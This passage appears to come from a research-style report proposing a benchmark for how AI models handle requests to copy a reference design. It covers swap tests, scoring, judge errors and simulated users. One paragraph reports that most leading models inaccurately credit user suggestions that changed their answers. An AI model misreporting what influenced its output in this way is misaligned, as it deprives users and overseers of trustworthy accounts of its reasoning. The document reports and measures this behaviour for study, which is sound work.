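This could easily happen at the clinic. Suppose the owner says that older patients must be able to read the text, and the assistant asks which green she prefers. She picks one, sees it on the finished page and approves the design, without noticing that the pale green text is too faint for those patients. The assistant could reduce this risk by listing the requirements it has checked and the choices it made without asking, although none of these studies tested whether users would read such a list.

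## How to test an assistant on these requests

AmbiBench, the photo-grading test and the ToMigo study each cover part of the clinic owner's problem, but none had people record in advance both the features they wanted copied and the ones they didn't.

The test described here is a proposal. It combines methods that researchers have already used separately, and it has no results yet.

### The proposed design

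The researchers recruit a few hundred people who need something made, such as a web page, a letter or a poster.

1. Each person finds a reference and writes a request in their own words.
2. Before seeing any output, the person goes through a list of the reference's features and marks each one *must match*, *may match*, *must not match* or *can't say yet*.
3. The assistant receives only the reference and the request, and does the job several times, because its output varies from run to run.
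4. Judges who haven't seen the person's marks record which features each output shares with the reference.

People write the request first because a list of features would remind them to mention things they would normally leave out. They still need the list afterwards, because people often omit what seems obvious to them (*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, 2026) and would probably leave it out of their own list too.

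The *can't say yet* mark separates vague requests whose user can't yet say what they want from those whose user has a clear wish, worded it badly, and could explain it if asked. In a made-up case of the first kind from *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026), a manager asks a colleague to look into an account, rejects the written analysis, and can't say what they wanted instead.

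The researchers then vary three things:

| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Wording | "Make mine like this"; the person's own request; a request that states every *must match* and *must not match* |
| References | One; three from the same person, each with its own marks |
| Questions | Not allowed; allowed, with the person answering |

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 conditions. The fully stated request lets researchers distinguish skill at copying from skill at inference. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) applies the same idea to software operations by making instructions vaguer while keeping the correct action fixed. When the assistant may ask questions, researchers can use a scheme from *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) to sort its replies by whether it asked, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of noticing that anything was unclear.

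### The swap test

Suppose the reference has two columns and 90% of the assistant's pages have two columns. It is tempting to conclude that the assistant copies layout 90% of the time. But it may like two columns anyway. In a *swap test*, the researchers change that one feature of the reference, keep everything else fixed and run the assistant again. If 50% of its pages still have two columns when the reference has one, then

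effect of the reference = 90% − 50% = 40 percentage points.

The test needs many runs. The 95% margin of error on those 40 points is about 36 points either way with ten runs for each version of the reference, and about 11 with 100 runs each.

An edit can also change the output for reasons unrelated to the feature. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions given to DeepSeek-R1. The model changed 14.9% of its answers, but it also changed 14.1% when the questions were only reworded, so the first figure alone is not evidence of gender bias. When the researchers reanalysed an earlier study that had reported effects of gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. Comparing edits with rewordings can still detect real effects, as it did for gender bias in guessing people's occupations from their biographies.

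Changing the bakery's page from two columns to one also moves the photographs and lengthens the page. The researchers should therefore make another edit of about the same size that keeps the columns, such as reordering the sections, and see how often the output's layout changes. StyleComposer's measures of response and drift serve a similar purpose.

Removing the reference shows the assistant's usual behaviour. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) did this with hints in question-answering in *Did the Model Use That?* They withheld a hint and asked the question four more times. They counted the hint as influential if the model had given the suggested answer with it but did so at most once in the four tries without it.

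When tested on whether they could report such influences themselves, nine of eleven leading models credited a user's suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini credited it in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases where it had made no difference. Asking an assistant whether it took the columns from the bakery is therefore a poor substitute for the swap test, at least for now. Training on the results of such removals raised one small model's score from 0.49 to 0.86, where 0.5 is chance.

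None of these tests shows what the user wanted. A 40-point effect on layout is good if the person marked the layout *must match* and bad if they marked it *must not match*.

### Scoring the results

Suppose a person marks two features *must match* and two *must not match*. The penalties are the same as in the poster example, 2 for a miss and 1 for an unwanted copy, plus 0.3 for each question. Features marked *may match* carry no penalty either way.

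| What the assistant does | Misses | Unwanted copies | Questions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies all four features | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Copies one intended feature and nothing else | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Copies nothing | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Asks one question, then gets everything right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Asks seven questions, then gets everything right | 0 | 0 | 7 | 2.1 |

The assistants in the top two rows have the same total penalty, but one copies too much and the other too little. A developer who saw only the totals wouldn't know whether to make the assistant copy more or less. The tie also depends on the penalties chosen for each kind of error, and some users mind unwanted copies more than others do.

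Reports should count missed features, unwanted copies and clarifying questions separately, so that readers can decide how much each matters. A single score can hide large differences between measures. In *AM-Bench* (2026), omitting or blurring a task's constraints lowered agents' completion rate by only 2.1 percentage points but lowered their compliance with those constraints by 73 points.

The 0.3 is a placeholder. Researchers could estimate it by asking participants afterwards whether they would rather have answered the question or corrected the mistake.

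### When people read a request differently

The marks show what a person wanted, but the request may not contain enough information for anyone to work it out. To check this, the researchers can show the request and the reference to ten strangers and have them guess the marks. If all ten correctly guess that the clinic owner wants the booking button, the assistant should have known too. If six guess that she wants the green and four that she doesn't, a wrong guess is forgivable, and the assistant could sensibly have asked her.

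*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition on learning from disagreement, in which entrants predicted both how a group's answers would divide and what each member would answer. An assistant could be scored in a similar way. It could estimate the chance that she wants the green, and the researchers could compare that estimate with the strangers' split and with her own mark. Her mark matters more because she has to use the page, but comparing the estimate with the split shows whether the assistant can tell an open question from a settled one.

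Judges also disagree, for instance about whether a page sounds friendly. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, recommend letting human raters mark every answer they consider reasonable instead of forcing them to pick one. When the researchers compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, the model selected by the usual way of checking judges against people performed 34% worse than the one selected by their approach.

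*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes the related risk that a model will settle on one meaning for a term that has several legitimate ones. A model that judged every page by one meaning of "friendly" would make the scores look more consistent than people's opinions are.

### Users who change their minds

People need criteria to grade AI outputs, but they discover some of those criteria only by grading. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) introduced the term *criteria drift* for this. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) studied it in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, where ten experts in nutrition or maths teaching and ten lay users wrote criteria before and after reading three AI answers.

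After reading the answers, people added criteria about things the answers had left out or got wrong, but also criteria that matched what the answers happened to contain. One dietitian, for example, now wanted a bulleted list of foods under the recommendations. If participants marked the features they wanted only after seeing a page, an assistant could get credit for features they liked just because the page had them, which is the main reason to record the marks first.

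But early marks can go out of date for good reasons. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, model a user who asks for a poem about an animal, sees one about a dog and realises that they want a pet. If *Iₜ* is the set of wishes the user can state at turn *t*, then

*Iₜ*₊₁ = *Iₜ* ∪ {more specific wishes that the assistant's reply brought out}.

Users can't ask for a wish until it enters the set. In the simulations, one model did worse after the researchers told it to help users discover their intent, because it mostly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer yet. In a study with 75 people, assistants trained to offer concrete options satisfied users more and finished sooner. This model of users' wishes assumes that they only accumulate, but one participant in the ToMigo study gave up the beach bar they had asked for. *The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) also raises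 the possibility that users who start with similar aims may end up with different ones after seeing different proposals.

Participants should mark the features they want reproduced before seeing the output and again afterward, without looking at their first marks. The first marks measure how well the assistant inferred what the person wanted, and the second show whether the person is content with the result. Because some answers change for no clear reason, a control group should mark twice without seeing any output. If 10% of marks change in the control group and 25% change among people who saw the output, seeing it accounts for about 15 percentage points.

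In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The reliability of the ratings was 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers also rated a batch of AI-generated ideas each time, and a system tuned to their first ratings chose the second batch. The second batch appeared to be better, but the improvement disappeared once the team accounted for changes in the ratings of the repeated idea.

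### Judges that miss subtle features

A program can count columns and check spelling, but judging tone and visual style takes a person or a model. Automatic scores can be weak substitutes for that judgment. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026), people rated how well each summary suited its audience. Their ratings correlated at only 0.37 with a standard measure of how similar the summary was to the person's edited version.

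Missed features make an assistant look better at avoiding unwanted copies and worse at including intended ones. The researchers can measure the problem by planting known features in some pages. Let *d* be the share of planted features that the judge finds and *f* the share of pages without the feature where the judge reports it anyway. If *p* is the true rate of copying, the judge will report

*q* = *dp* + *f*(1 − *p*), so *p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

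Suppose a judge finds 60% of planted bakery phrases, wrongly flags 5% of clean pages and reports such phrases in 27% of the assistant's pages. Correcting for the judge's errors gives a true rate of about 40%. This correction works only if the planted phrases are about as hard to spot as the ones the assistant copies on its own.

### Simulated users

Recruiting hundreds of people is slow and expensive, so many researchers have a language model play the user. Gröner and Chiou's study, published in June 2026, tested whether simulated users lead to the same conclusions as real ones. GPT-4o summarised short Wikipedia articles, and a user edited each summary to suit an audience, such as young children or busy managers. One version of the system did not use the edits. Another put the last five pairs of original and edited summaries in its prompt, and another kept a running list of the preferences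 it had inferred. A summary scored higher the more it resembled the user's edited version.

GPT-4o also simulated the users in the first experiment. For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 76 people, of whom 64 finished. They excluded 18 who took less than five minutes and 16 who left the first summary unchanged, which left 30.

| | GPT-4o as the user | People |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 36 runs of 20 summaries | 30 people, 10 summaries each |
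| Audiences | Four | Two |
| Examples in the prompt | Better than ignoring the edits after one round | No significant improvement from first summary to last |
| Running list of preferences | Better than ignoring the edits after one round | Significant improvement, in a group of eight |
| Average length of edited summaries for children | 157.3 tokens | 87.6 tokens |

Gröner and Chiou distrusted the improvement in the group of eight, who had mostly just deleted sentences. They concluded from the human experiment that learning from edits had no benefit, which contradicts the simulation's results.

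That contradiction is weaker than it seems, because the human groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, and the main comparisons differed. The simulation compared each method with ignoring the edits, while the human experiment compared each group's first and last summaries. There is stronger evidence that people and GPT-4o edit differently. GPT-4o made more extreme and more consistent changes, so its preferences were easier to infer. PROSE also used GPT-4o to play the users, which is a reason to be cautious about its results.

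Larger studies of customer service also found differences between simulated users and people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same 165 tasks to the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, who tended to supply details early and stay polite when things went wrong. Only 1% of the messages GPT-4o wrote as a user were short, compared with 29% of people's. These simulations therefore underrepresent users like an owner who writes four words.

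*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only the model that played the user moved an agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. The study also tested the agent with people in the United States on 18 tasks, chosen so that its success rates with simulated users were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The average success rate was 50% with simulated users and 45.2% with people. These averages are fairly close, but with people the agent completed 30.8% of the tasks it had always failed with simulated users, and only 39.0% of those it had completed 60% of the time. Selection may explain some of this, since an agent with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Simulated users also predicted results less well for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English.

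Better simulators may help. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained assistants with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. An assistant trained with a model that was only told to act as a user beat the original assistant 51% of the time, which is close to chance. One trained with a simulator fitted to real users' messages beat it 58% of the time. But the four specialised simulators that Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried resembled people less than the best general models did. The most favourable evidence comes from *SimulatorArena* (2025), which used 909 conversations about maths tutoring and document writing. Simulators with detailed user profiles rated assistants much as people did, with a correlation of 0.7.

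Requests to copy an example are also hard to simulate, because how much a reference reveals depends on how people choose references, and nobody knows this well enough to program it. If a simulated user picked at random from the posters that fit, an assistant that used the size principle would do well because the principle was built into the test.

Real people should therefore choose the references and mark the features. Simulated users can still help find bugs and compare many versions of an assistant cheaply. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, and reporting whether the agents still rank in the same order.

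### Inference or a lucky default

If the clinic owner and the dentist send the same page with the same four words, no assistant can tell them apart. A test can measure inference only when the requests contain some evidence of what each person wants, such as the dentist mentioning his blue sign. The most informative cases are therefore pairs of requests that share a reference but come from people who want different things.

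A high score alone is weak evidence that an assistant can infer what each person wants, because many people want the same things. Suppose 80 of 100 people want the reference's colours and 20 don't. An assistant that always copies the colours would be right for 80 of them, so it could score as well as one that adjusts to the request.

| | Always copies | Adjusts to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Copies for the 80 who want the colours | 80 | 72 |
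| Copies for the 20 who don't | 20 | 12 |
| People served correctly | 80 | 80 |
| Difference in copying rate between the groups | 0 points | 30 points |
| Cost, at 2 per miss and 1 per unwanted copy | 20 | 28 |

Both assistants are right for 80 people, but only the second shows signs of inferring what each person wants. Its mistakes also do users more harm, because it leaves out the colours for eight people who wanted them. An assistant with some ability to infer intent can therefore be worse than one that follows a good default, so researchers should report both the difference between the groups and the harm from mistakes.

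To find out how well a default can work, the researchers can use the marks from half of the participants to write a fixed rule, such as "copy the layout and colours, never the name", and then apply it to the other half.

| Comparison | Points to inference | Points to a lucky default |
|---|---|---|
| Swap a feature in the reference | The output follows the change for people who want the feature, and much less for people who don't | The output follows equally for both groups, or for neither |
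| Keep the reference and change the request | The output changes to suit the new request | The output stays the same |
| Compare with the fixed rule | Fewer errors for people with unusual wishes, without more errors for everyone else | About the same errors as the rule |

If an assistant asks about the colours and then gets them right, the researchers should count that case separately, not in either column, because the assistant found out what the person wanted without inferring it.

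An assistant could get a good result through a simple association, such as keeping a page blue whenever the request contains the word "blue". The test should therefore include requests where that association gives the wrong answer. For example, a dentist who writes that he is replacing his blue sign with a green one should get the bakery's green.
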